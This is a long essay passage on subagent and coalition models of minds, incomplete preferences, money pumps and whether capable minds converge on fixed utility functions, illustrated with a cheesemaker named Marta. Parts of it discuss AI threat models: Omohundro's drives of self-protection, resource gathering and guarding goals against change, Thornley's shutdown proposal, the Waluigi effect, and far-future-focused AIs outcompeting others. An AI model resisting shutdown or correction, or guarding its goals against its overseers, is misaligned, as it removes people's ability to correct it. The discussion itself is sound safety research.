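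This is a smaller departure from Harsanyi than the couple's coin. The starting weights never change, and the policy as a whole maximises a weighted sum of the utility each person expects. If the two people hold the same beliefs, the weights stay at their starting values and the policy follows Harsanyi's formula, which gives no reason to prefer a coin flip. A Pareto-optimal policy can still be unfair. Critch points out that serving only one person is also Pareto-optimal. He adds that people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, and that the result assumes each person knows what the other believes and still disagrees.

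In a mind, this rule would shift influence towards the parts that understand the world best, somewhat as Salamon's model gives credit to a planner whose bets succeed. But a part that forecasts badly can still care about something worthwhile. If the part of Marta that looks after her neighbours always expects people to recover sooner than they do, its weight will keep shrinking over the years, even though her neighbours need her just as much. Critch suggests that someone whose mind worked this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

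### Coalitional agency

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, draws on Garrabrant's work. He proposes thinking of an agent's goals as parts that look after their own interests and have some awareness of their situation. The parts bargain with one another and with the agent's wish to make its goals more systematic. Outside pressures affect the strength of each part's position but don't settle the result. The result depends heavily on where the agent started, because even a simple part can secure some influence before cleverer ones develop. Ngo says his own childhood goals still considerably affect what he does.

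No court will enforce the parts' agreements, so something else has to make them binding. Ngo tentatively suggests an argument from symmetry. If he breaks his past self's commitments, he has no reason to expect his future self to keep the ones he makes now. He describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, which he says is usually easy because he is smarter than they were and has more resources. It is harder for Parfit's Russian nobleman, who would have to give up his land. The argument gives him some reason to honour the deed, but he could decide that the land is worth more to him than being able to count on his seventy-year-old self to keep his commitments.

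In later work Ngo argues that parts should bargain over procedures rather than weights. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, a joint agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be so indifferent that the slightest incentive could sway it. Flipping a coin is fairer, but the loser has a strong motive to back out. Ngo prefers procedures in which each part does best by participating honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. Parts could also divide decisions by type, vote, or hold vetoes, though vetoes can leave the agent's preferences incomplete.

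A critic of this proposal argues that two agents who merge will want a Pareto-optimal result, and that they can always get one by becoming a single agent with a fixed utility function, after at most a coin flip to choose the function. Ngo replies that the critic treats lying and backing out as details, and that real bargainers can't foresee every situation their joint agent will face. The critic seems right about an idealised merger, in which everyone knows everything relevant and keeps their word. Marta is in the situation Ngo describes, because she had to divide her time for years before she knew that canals would interest her.

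Coalitions also have a practical drawback, because an organisation that consults everyone about everything tends to become dysfunctional. Ngo suggests clear boundaries between the parts' responsibilities. For example, the part concerned with canals needn't be consulted about rennet.

### When every part gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, look for conditions under which combining parts benefits all of them. They represent each part as a set of probabilities over outcomes, which describe both what the part tends to bring about and what it wants. A part's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because most neural networks, including language models, learn by maximising it.

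*Logarithmic pooling* combines the parts' probabilities into a single distribution. For each outcome, we raise each part's probability to the power of that part's weight and multiply the results. We then scale these products so they add up to 1 across all outcomes. A part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

Both parts gain in this example. Marta can spend a Saturday selling cheese at a canal festival, working in the shed or reading in the archive. The parts have equal weights, so each pooled figure starts as the square root of the product of the two parts' figures. For the shed, this is √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03.

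| Saturday | Cheesemaking part | Canal part | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal festival | 90% | 90% | 93.75% |
| Shed | 9% | 1% | 3.125% |
| Archive | 1% | 9% | 3.125% |

Each part's expected utility rises from about −0.358 on its own to about −0.318 under the pool. The pool makes the festival more likely, and this outweighs the extra chance that each part will get the day it likes least.

Lee and colleagues prove that the parts can't all gain when there are only two outcomes. The pooled probability lies between the two parts' own probabilities, so whichever part leans more strongly towards its favourite gets less of it than before. With three or more outcomes, there are always some sets of parts that can all gain.

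Lee and colleagues also prove that the parts can't all gain if we average their probabilities. In the example, averaging leaves the festival at 90 per cent and gives the other days 5 per cent each, and each part's expected utility falls to about −0.445. Averaging amounts to choosing one part at random and letting it decide, much like the couple's coin. The couple may still be right to like the coin, because Alice compares it with having to live in Boston, while Lee and colleagues compare averaging with what each part would get if it had full control.

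Some of their other results show limits to what a coalition can do for its parts. For any number of parts, there are sets that can't be combined to everyone's benefit, whatever positive weights are chosen. A part can also gain without the smaller parts inside it gaining. Marta's cheesemaking part might benefit from festival Saturdays while a smaller part of it that only wants quiet mornings in the shed does worse. But if a combined agent can be divided into parts that all gain, so can any agent with similar enough probabilities, which means a coalition of this kind can survive small changes.

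Part of the gain in the example comes from how the model treats a part that acts alone. The cheesemaking part likes the festival best, yet without the canal part it still spends one Saturday in a hundred in the archive. A part that always did its favourite thing would have nothing to gain from joining another. Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent in this model can be divided into any number of different parts, so being able to describe Marta as a pool of five parts is no evidence that she has five.

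Lee and colleagues apply the theory to language models, particularly to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. In their mathematics, if trainers strengthen a benevolent component but keep the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, some component opposed to it must usually gain weight too. They also calculate that bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it would reduce bad behaviour more than strengthening the benevolent one alone. They call this a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such components in any particular model.

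### Writing fairness into the outcomes

Defenders of independence reply that the coin example describes the couple's outcomes too crudely. Living in Atlanta after a fair toss is different from living there because Alice got her way. Suppose the couple assigns 1 to living in either city after a fair toss and 0 to living in either without one. The toss is then worth 1 however it lands, and choosing a city without a toss is worth 0. An ordinary utility function ranks the coin higher, and independence holds. One of Garrabrant's critics does the same with the California story, including in each outcome whether Bob got the job offer. The critic finds this cleaner because the couple then simply cares about events in the world.

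Salamon accepts that one could say Alice and Bob care about a fair process and obey independence, but she finds it more natural to say that they violate it. The problem with the first description is that one could explain "literally any pattern of behaviour" this way, as one participant in the discussion of her essay points out. The neighbourly part's claim to Marta's hours has the same problem.

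The new outcomes also fit the theorem badly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent has preferences over every lottery, including one that is certain to result in Boston after a fair toss. But a toss that is certain to result in Boston isn't fair. Another participant in the same discussion similarly complains that the standard theories require agents to rank logically impossible scenarios.

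Rewriting the outcomes creates another problem for anyone who also wants to keep Harsanyi's theorem. If Alice and Bob care only about where they live, each is indifferent between Atlanta after a toss and Atlanta without one. Harsanyi assumes that the couple must then be indifferent too, so it can't value the toss. The defence succeeds only if Alice and Bob themselves care about fairness. Many people do, but it is hard to say whether the part of Marta that wants to be in the shed cares whether it lost fairly.

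A defender can still make the claim testable by writing the utility function down in advance. Suppose the couple values each option at the average of Alice's and Bob's utilities, plus a bonus of 0.2 for using a fair toss. The coin is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Suppose they could also move to a third city, which each likes as much as a 55 per cent chance of their own first choice. A couple with the bonus still flips the coin, because the new city is worth only 0.55 to them. A couple that multiplies expected utilities moves to the new city, because it scores 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, while the coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

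## A market in peppers and mushrooms, and whether trade produces one utility function

Traders in a market share much less than Garrabrant's couple, who had to share one city. Each trader owns separate goods and can refuse any deal that leaves her worse off. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, argued that such a market models many real minds better than an agent with a fixed utility function does. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed, and they debated the question using an example with two traders and two goods.

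### Peppers and mushrooms

The traders, another Alice and Bob, own peppers and mushrooms. If a trader has p peppers and m mushrooms, the utilities are

Alice: log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m)

Bob: log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m)

With logarithms, as with square roots, each extra pepper adds less utility than the one before. A number's base-100 logarithm is half its base-10 logarithm, so Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms, and Bob gives mushrooms twice the weight of peppers. If p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms a trader has, Alice gains from a trade exactly when it raises her p × p × m, and Bob gains exactly when it raises his p × m × m.

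Suppose the price is 3 peppers for 1 mushroom. Alice stops trading when she has 6 times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob when he has 1.5 times as many. (The example as first published swaps these two ratios, so the holdings and the outside offer here are corrected.) If Alice has 60 peppers and 10 mushrooms, her product is 36,000 (60 × 60 × 10). Selling a mushroom for 3 peppers would lower it to 35,721, and buying one would lower it to 35,739, so she doesn't trade. Bob likewise has no reason to trade when he has 15 peppers and 10 mushrooms.

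An outsider offers the market 30 peppers for 5 mushrooms. If Bob has almost nothing, the decision is up to Alice. Her product would rise from 36,000 to 90 × 90 × 5 = 40,500, so she accepts. If Alice has almost nothing and Bob has his 15 peppers and 10 mushrooms, his product would fall from 1,500 to 45 × 5 × 5 = 1,125, so he refuses. The market price was 3 peppers per mushroom in both cases. Bob would refuse even if he owned Alice's 60 peppers and 10 mushrooms. So no utility function over the market's total stock can predict whether it will accept the trade, because the answer depends on who owns the stock.

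Soares replied that this is the wrong set of outcomes. A market can reasonably treat "Alice gains 30 peppers" and "Bob gains 30 peppers" as different outcomes, and it may well have a utility function over who owns what.

Wentworth's answer was a pair of trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms, so Alice refuses. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms, so Bob refuses. If they accepted both, Alice would gain 2 peppers and Bob would break even. She could then give him one, leaving each a pepper better off. Nobody can money-pump this market, but Alice and Bob miss a certain gain by refusing the trades.

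Soares thought that traders who wanted peppers would find some way to pay each other on the side. With the holdings above, they could do better still by taking only the first trade and having Bob give Alice 3 peppers for her consent. Even without side payments, they could agree on a policy. Suppose the next offer is equally likely to give Alice a million dollars and take one dollar from Bob, or the reverse. If they promise in advance to accept either offer, each expects to gain about half a million dollars.

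Wentworth agreed that much of this holds for clever traders. But he pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus, which also compete for energy, will never negotiate a side deal, and that plenty of human traders don't either. He still thought most people are better described as systems nobody can money-pump than as agents with a fixed utility function. Soares accepted that many existing systems miss certain gains, but he didn't expect very intelligent ones to miss them.

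### A committee whose members hold vetoes

Wentworth had set out the general idea in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines a committee of two choosing between plain, pepperoni and mushroom pizza, where a change goes through only if neither member loses by it. One member cares only about pepperoni, and the other only about mushrooms. If they start with a plain pizza, they accept the first topping they are offered. After that they never swap, because the member who got her topping would veto the change.

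The committee's preferences are incomplete, since it has no ranking of pepperoni and mushroom. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would swap back and forth for free, whereas the committee keeps what it has. The committee also can't trade its way back to something it gave up, because every change it makes leaves at least one member better off and none worse off.

A committee's history also matters, because two committees with the same members can end up with different pizzas if they hear the same offers in a different order. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats New York as two separate options, depending on where the traveller came from. The traveller can't swap one of these New Yorks for the other, so he never has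 to rank them.

Wentworth argues that some committee with vetoes fits any preferences without cycles, at least when there are finitely many options. The more complicated the preferences, the more members the committee may need. The model is so flexible that fitting a committee to Marta's choices would be no evidence that she has parts. Wentworth would like to look inside the brain, and he imagines an AI that scans a complete human one and works out the preferences in it. He bets that it would find something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one, though he suspects that neither picture is complete.

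Real minds don't seem to require unanimity either. One commenter on the essay suggested that a mind looks like a committee with vetoes once we ignore the parts that don't care about a decision or are too weak to block it.

### A contract that removes the vetoes

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Soares with convincing him that a committee with incomplete preferences does miss out on something, and that its members can fix this by making a contract before any offers arrive. They use themselves as the committee. These are their utilities for three toppings:

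| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. The pair's missing preferences can't be treated as ties, because if anchovy tied with both mushroom and pepperoni, those two would have to tie with each other.

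Suppose John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Using invented chances, say they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy the rest. They then get one offer, to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, depending on which they have.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
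|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both always give way | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always gives way, David one time in three | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would never sign the second contract, because he would lose too many anchovy pizzas. The third contract fixes this with a random draw that keeps the chance of anchovy the same as it was without a contract. The only change is that mushroom is replaced by pepperoni, which both of them like better.

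They make the draw when they sign. One time in three, David loses his veto, and from then on the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Otherwise it ranks both pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom but won't swap either of those two for the other. Wentworth and Lorell treat this missing preference as a harmless tie, so in both cases a utility function now describes the committee.

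Wentworth and Lorell think a committee's members can gain from a contract of this sort whenever the committee prefers one option to another but has no ranking between either of them and some third option. The members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until no such gaps are left. If they are right, vetoes are only a stage on the way to a fixed utility function, although chance may help decide which one. Wentworth and Lorell also ask economists who say that markets have no single utility function why they aren't rich, since if the gaps are real, somebody could arrange the missing contracts and take a cut.

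The argument shows that a good deal exists, but the members still have to agree on one. With these numbers, both gain if the probability that David gives way is between one sixth and two thirds. John would prefer two thirds and David one sixth, and since nobody can compare their utilities directly, they need some idea of what is fair. Bargains like this sometimes break down. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1980s that when a buyer and a seller each keep private what a good is worth to them, no voluntary and self-financing arrangement can guarantee every trade that would benefit both.

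Wentworth and Lorell list other weak points in their own argument. Unless David and John expect roughly the same offers, there may be no contract that both find attractive, though they could perhaps bet on their differing expectations. David and John also plan carefully when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. That is odd for a person, but it makes more sense if evolution or a designer chose the preferences beforehand.

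### Living with gaps

This argument draws on an older assumption, common among AI safety researchers, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue some plan that is worse by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people usually cite and concluded that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects utility functions to axioms but doesn't involve losses. The "Dutch book" results do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete.

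Money pumps are a more serious threat to incomplete preferences. Suppose Marta has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. She might then swap the egg for the album, and later swap the album for the same egg with a dollar's worth of damage, losing a dollar through two swaps she didn't object to.

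Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Marta has given up the undamaged egg, so she refuses the damaged one and keeps the album. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, because she didn't prefer the damaged egg to the album.

Many readers objected to *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter called the title plainly wrong and wanted a better case against completeness, and others thought "coherence theorem" could mean something looser than Thornley allowed. The policy, which does stop this money pump, matters more than the dispute over the title.

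In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that David and John need their contract only because they judge each offer separately. They could instead compare whole sequences of trades, rule out any sequence if another available one is better for at least one of them and no worse for the other, and choose freely among the rest. He calls this the Caprice Rule. If they have mushroom and know they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they never keep the mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni. They may end with pepperoni or stop at anchovy, and they still have no preference between those two.

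Wentworth replied that this requires them to know which trades are coming, and people rarely do. Thornley answered that probabilities are enough. Suppose that once they have anchovy, there is an even chance that someone will offer pepperoni, and they would take it. Trading the mushroom for anchovy then raises David's expected utility from 1 to 2.5 and leaves John's at 2, so the rule requires them to trade. If the chance is only 40 per cent, John's expected utility from trading is 1.8, so they have no preference and may do either. If the offer of pepperoni is a complete surprise, they can miss out on it, but they had no reason beforehand to change their preferences.

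The Caprice Rule suits a single person with gaps in her preferences better than it suits a committee. If the pepperoni never arrives, or David changes his mind when it does, John is left with anchovy. John would therefore want a promise from David before giving up the mushroom, so they would again need a contract.

Sami Petersen extended the defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, the agent discards the inferior plans among those it can still carry out, then avoids any that were inferior to a plan available earlier. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow this rule and be invulnerable, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proofs don't depend on the decisions being few or simple, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint that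 Thornley's examples were too small.

Wentworth accepted that such an agent avoids losses, but he doubted that the gaps in its preferences would last. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If so, the fact that it could have picked another plan makes little practical difference. Petersen's essay had already discussed a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. Petersen answered Wentworth that such a pick doesn't reveal a preference, because the agent might pick differently if it faced the same options again.

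Unforeseen options can settle a choice between things a person has never ranked against each other, but Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose Marta turns down a two-week cheese course to spend a month in the canal archive. Later someone unexpectedly lets her choose again, between the archive and a one-week cheese course. By Petersen's rule she must choose the archive, because she has already refused something better than the one-week course, even though she never ranked cheese against canals. Yet if she can rank the options within each kind but never across kinds, she remains free to choose at least the best option of each kind, no matter how many unexpected options she has had.

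Petersen's proofs show that incomplete preferences need not lead to exploitation, but researchers still dispute whether a capable agent would keep its preferences incomplete. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will be useful but won't resist being switched off. He was still developing the proposal in September 2025. It could fail if such agents had good reason to fill in the missing preferences.

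Philosophers are also still working out what incomplete preferences require when outcomes are uncertain. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level on your ranking and a better chance of reaching some. This is easy to apply when preferences are complete, but someone with incomplete preferences has no single ranking to supply the levels. In AI safety, the argument was still going on in May 2026, when the post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* cited Petersen's results.

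### Would Marta's projects merge?

Marta could face David and John's problem on Saturdays. Her cheesemaking part might prefer the shed, then the provincial archive, which is next to a cheese market, then the local archive. Her canal part might prefer the provincial archive, then the local one, then the shed. If each part can veto any change of plan, she may spend years of Saturdays at the local archive, though both parts prefer the provincial one.

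With the same utilities and chances as in the pizza example, the canal part would agree to let shed days replace local archive days, and the cheesemaking part would agree to give up one shed day in three for the provincial archive. This contract is hard to enforce on the Saturday when the cheesemaking part has to give up a shed day, because the shed is right there and the canal part has already made its concession. If David broke their contract, John could in principle sue him, but the canal part has no court. Something like Ainslie's personal rules might enforce the contract, if breaking it would make Marta expect to break the next one. If nothing enforces it, the vetoes stay, and so does the gap between her projects. Wentworth's remark about the pancreas also applies here, because a part that only pushes for what it wants can't make a contract.

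The right contract also depends on how much Marta knows about her Saturdays. One shed day in three suits only particular odds, and if the provincial archive starts opening far more often than she expected, the cheesemaking part could end up worse off than it was with its veto. A contract that adjusts to what she learns would be safer but harder to agree on. If she knew the whole year's calendar in January, she could compare plans for the year, throw out any that both parts like less than some other plan, and pick one of the rest. She would stop wasting Saturdays at the local archive without having to decide whether she prefers canals or cheese.

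Wentworth and Lorell's argument assumes a fixed set of options and a fixed committee, but Marta's interest in canals came late, and any earlier bargain between cheese and neighbours would have left it out. If the new interest gets a veto, the gaps return and the whole bargain has to be renegotiated. If it doesn't, it is bound by a bargain made without it, which the rest of her has little reason to reopen. Marta seems to have done something closer to the first, since she found three hours a week for the canals. If a new interest turns up every few years and she makes room for it each time, her projects may never finish merging.

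## Whether a mind with many cares would become a paperclip maximiser

Marta keeps taking up new interests, so her projects may never merge. Several AI safety researchers have argued that a much more capable mind would merge its projects, because it would lose too much by leaving them loosely joined. It is less clear how close this would bring it to a paperclip maximiser, since a mind could settle on a fixed utility function and still value cheese, neighbours and canals. To become something like a paperclip maximiser, it would also have to lose most of its cares, and the arguments for convergence differ in how much they support that.

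### Omohundro on protecting goals

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the best-known case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost any capable AI system, whatever its goal, would try to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources unless its designers took care to prevent this. It would also resolve inconsistent preferences, because they waste resources, and guard its utility function against changes, as Bostrom had argued too. In one of his examples, an agent that loves books has a strong reason to stop an arsonist from altering it to enjoy burning them, because the altered agent would destroy its own collection. Others make the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want to kill anyone.

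Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent short of memory might drop part of its utility function to save space. An agent with enemies might visibly acquire a desire for revenge so that they would be more likely to leave it alone.

None of this gives an agent a reason to have fewer cares. If Marta reasoned like Gandhi, she would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her cheesemaking, her neighbours or her canals. A mind that followed Omohundro's argument strictly would keep all the cares it had, though it would refuse new ones.

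### Value systematisation

Richard Ngo describes how a mind could lose cares without anyone tampering with it. His essay *Value systematization* (2023) defines this as an agent learning to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

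Marta might notice that her cheesemaking and her canal history both preserve something the area would otherwise lose. If she came to care about preservation itself, she could often decide how to spend a Saturday by asking which activity preserves more. But her old cares would be less secure. If filming retired boatmen preserved more than a year of cheesemaking did, she would have no reason left to make cheese. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

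In Ngo's account, a mind has to trade simplicity against *conservatism*, by which he means preserving the values and goals it already has. People seem to want simplicity most in morality, and rarely want to systematise their taste in food. He also describes an opposite process, value concretisation, in which a broad value narrows, as when someone who wanted to do good in general comes to care mainly about one cause. Together, the two processes could lead a mind to drop a care that doesn't fit. If Marta's new principle covers the cheese and the canals but not the neighbours, her care for the neighbours becomes a complicated exception, and dropping it would make her values much simpler.

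Ngo doubts that the process would go as far as paperclips. He discusses "molecular squiggles", the example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now uses in place of paperclips. A future full of squiggles would be bad by the agent's earlier values, so an agent about as conservative as a person would hesitate to change so radically. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because they have more room to store complicated values. He adds that a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts a mind already uses. A mind that thinks about the world at many scales may find "power" or "human flourishing" nearly as simple as a molecular shape. He does worry, however, that curiosity and a habit of stockpiling resources could merge into a desire for power over the world.

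One commenter objected that the process makes no sense for the agent going through it. If you value X, Y and Z for their own sake, discovering that a principle W covers all three gives you no reason to value W instead. You might use W as a shortcut, but you would keep checking it against X, Y and Z. On this view, people come to value the shortcut for its own sake because their values drift, which wouldn't happen to an ideal agent.

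Ngo replied that X, Y and Z are often too vague to preserve exactly. Before Darwin, people had some idea that organisms were well fitted to their environments, but they mixed it with theology, and Darwin's theory changed the idea as well as explaining it. Similarly, someone with a rule against lying and a rule about kindness may have no answer when the rules conflict, or when it is unclear what counts as a lie. She can keep the rules and accept the gaps, or adopt a principle that fills the gaps but changes the rules. Another participant suggested that she could also add an exception for each conflict, much as a chess player's rules become finer and more numerous with experience.

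Exceptions would probably be enough for Marta. Her problem is that she has too few Saturdays, and she is fairly clear about what good cheese and good history are. Ngo's process is stronger when a mind's values are vague and it keeps meeting situations they don't cover, which would be truer of an AI with enormous power than of a cheesemaker.

### Selection and the far future

Even if no mind simplified itself, simpler minds might outcompete more complex ones. *Consequentialists*, an essay explaining Yudkowsky's ideas about coherence, describes a hypothetical world of small animals with random sets of reflexes. An animal with one reflex to put things in its mouth and another to spit them out won't eat well. Animals that value calories at the same rate across all their reflexes waste less, hunt better and survive more often. Their advantage comes from everyday efficiency, so it doesn't depend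 on a dealer exploiting the others with a money pump.

The essay also answers the objection that anything can be described as maximising some utility function. Even a rock maximises the function that rewards doing exactly what that rock did. The essay therefore calls something an agent only to the extent that a *simple* utility function predicts its behaviour. If you put a hundred-dollar bill on a rock, the rock does nothing with it, and anybody can take it back.

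This is a good argument that successful creatures will coordinate how they get resources, but it supports much weaker conclusions about what they will use those resources for. Marta's parts could agree completely about earning money and saving time, and then divide the money and time among three projects. Selection in Baum's Hayek machine also produced hundreds of parts that worked together well without sharing a goal.

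Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on Salamon's essay that, other things equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will create more of them than an AI that also cares about humans remaining in control. He calls it self-evident that agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest, if outcompeting means having more effect on the distant future.

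Suppose two agents each start with 1 unit of wealth, which earns 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of each year's earnings on things it cares about now, so its wealth grows by 8 per cent a year. After 50 years they have about 117 and 47 units, and after a century the first has more than six times as much as the second. Neither has changed what it cares about. If the argument is right, agents that reinvest everything will own most of the future. That is worrying, but it doesn't mean that an agent like Marta would turn into a maximiser.

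One of Marta's cares could take over the others if her mind worked like an economy. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people in a lasting economy would end up with all the capital, and Robert Becker proved this for a simple model in 1980. If each part of Marta had its own money, a part that cared only about the distant future would keep saving, while the neighbourly part would spend its money whenever someone was ill. After enough years, the patient part could outbid all the others. Since hours can't be saved up, a standing claim to four hours a week would protect the neighbourly part better than money would.

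Salamon replied that agents who care only about the far future might have the most effect on it without outcompeting other agents in the ordinary sense, because they might achieve their goals by creating minds that care about other things. A mind that only wants to map one branch of mathematics might find it useful to map others too. Since supervising researchers takes effort, it might do best to create ones who love mathematics in general and let them work unsupervised. The future it shaped would then be full of minds unlike itself. Byrnes pointed out that Bostrom had listed similar cases, including one where other powerful agents can read an agent's mind and it gains by having goals they like. He thought that practical reasons like the effort of supervision would matter less to a machine that could easily modify itself.

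### Several stable forms of mind

In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, published in December 2024, Salamon questions whether capable minds all converge on one form. She guesses there may be several simple mathematical descriptions of "how to be a mind", each of which may be stable for a time. She compares the theorems that support convergence, including Omohundro's drives and the argument about Gandhi, to physics problems that assume a frictionless plane. Their conclusions hold exactly in the idealised case and approximately in some real ones. Different simplifying assumptions might lead to a different form of mind.

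Decision theory offers a small precedent. *Causal decision theory* assumes that an agent's thoughts affect the world only through its actions. *Updateless decision theory* also allows for someone, such as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who examines the agent's reasoning and acts on what they find. Each theory follows fairly simply from its assumptions, and the two recommend different choices. Salamon has seen people begin to reason like one or the other after hearing that they should.

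She thinks the same may be true of fixed utility. People who believe it is rational to calculate expected utility will get better at it with practice, which makes them more like the agent in the theory. Perhaps humans discovered that mathematics first and took it as a model to follow, but could as easily have found another. She notes that people in the past often followed friendships, roles and traditions even when these plainly worked against what they said they wanted. A mind might also resemble a fixed-utility agent in places without being one, as a small patch of a sphere looks flat.

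Salamon says she doesn't know whether she is right. She would like to prove it by demonstrating another stable form, but the economy is still only a tentative candidate. She also warns that other stable forms might still kill everyone if they became powerful enough.

### The assumptions Salamon doubts

Salamon lists several assumptions she thinks people make when they apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to real minds. One is independence, which the couple with the coin violates. The others concern how a mind relates to itself and its surroundings.

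She doubts that a mind can control itself without effort. A company that hires brilliant young scientists to be creative often has to spend a lot to make sure they never disrupt its goals or its normal work. A mind that keeps developing new creative processes may likewise need a lot of effort to control them. Marta's interest in canals developed without such control. It gave her a project she loves but took three hours a week from the cheese.

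She also suspects that an agent can sometimes gain by changing who it is. People get help by making friends, and their friends may want them to adopt certain ethics. Suppose a cooperative would lend Marta a copper vat, but only if she really cared about its other members, who are good at spotting pretence. Coming to care about them might then be the best plan even by her current standards. Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill doesn't apply here, because the change serves what Marta already wants.

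Another assumption is that an agent cares only about the external world, and not about how it decides. Marta might want to consider each of her projects before deciding how to spend a Saturday, even if she would have made the same choice without doing so.

Finally, people who use the theorem assume that an agent can reliably direct its choices at things in the outside world. In practice, an agent works from its own picture of the world, which contains errors. Salamon suggests that some ethical rules compensate for these errors. If you respect people because there is more to them than your idea of them, you will be honest with them even when you can't see how honesty would help. For an AI, the difficulty starts when it is built, because it is hard to make a mind that aims at real diamonds. A paperclip maximiser with this problem might pursue something that only matched its internal description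 of a paperclip.

### Byrnes, Habryka and Ngo

Byrnes thinks it is clearer to talk about caring about the future than about fixed utility. He believes any smart mind must care about the future to some extent, since a creature with no such preferences would just writhe around. But he doubts that this care must crowd out its other cares, so that someone who cared a lot about honesty and only a little about the distant future would, with enough intelligence and reflection, end up sacrificing honesty to the future. Someone had suggested to him that virtues become fuzzy when you think hard about them, while the state of the world is easier to pin down, but he didn't accept this argument.

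His main reason is that protecting one's goals helps with nearly anything one cares about, including honesty. He accepts that desires people endorse can crowd out desires they disown, so Marta's wish to be admired may be in more danger than her love of canals. He also notes that someone who wanted only to be virtuous could still build a ruthless paperclip maximiser by mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, thinks having a fixed utility function requires much less than Salamon supposes. He says the test is roughly whether someone can trick you into a series of bets that is sure to leave you worse off, though people imagine that the theorem describes a highly specific design for a mind. He could care about incentives that affect how his mind runs and still pass that test. Some complicated utility function would then fit his behaviour, though he might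 not have access to it or find it useful for making decisions. Salamon replied that the axioms are hard to interpret without a lasting mind that has lasting preferences. Another participant answered that without such a mind there is nothing to call rational or irrational.

Habryka's reading of the theorem is probably the better one, but it weakens the case for convergence. A function too complicated for anyone to write down might describe Tiffany Aching, or Marta in her most divided week. Another commenter pointed out that if anything can count as a consequence, we can no longer predict that an agent will seek resources and guard its goals. But they still worried about AIs that can modify themselves. An AI with even some tendency to pursue narrow goals has a reason to strengthen that tendency, and the modified AI has a reason to strengthen it further.

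Ngo agrees with Salamon that researchers should take the theorem less seriously, but he expects one elegant theory to replace it rather than several about equally compelling ones. He argues that the universe nearly always has more order than people can imagine beforehand. Before Darwin, nobody could have said what kind of theory would explain biology. Salamon answers with examples from biology, where several solutions often persist side by side. Eyes, sonar and a sense of smell serve some of the same purposes. Most animals inherit two sets of chromosomes, while male ants and bees have only one, and both systems seem stable.

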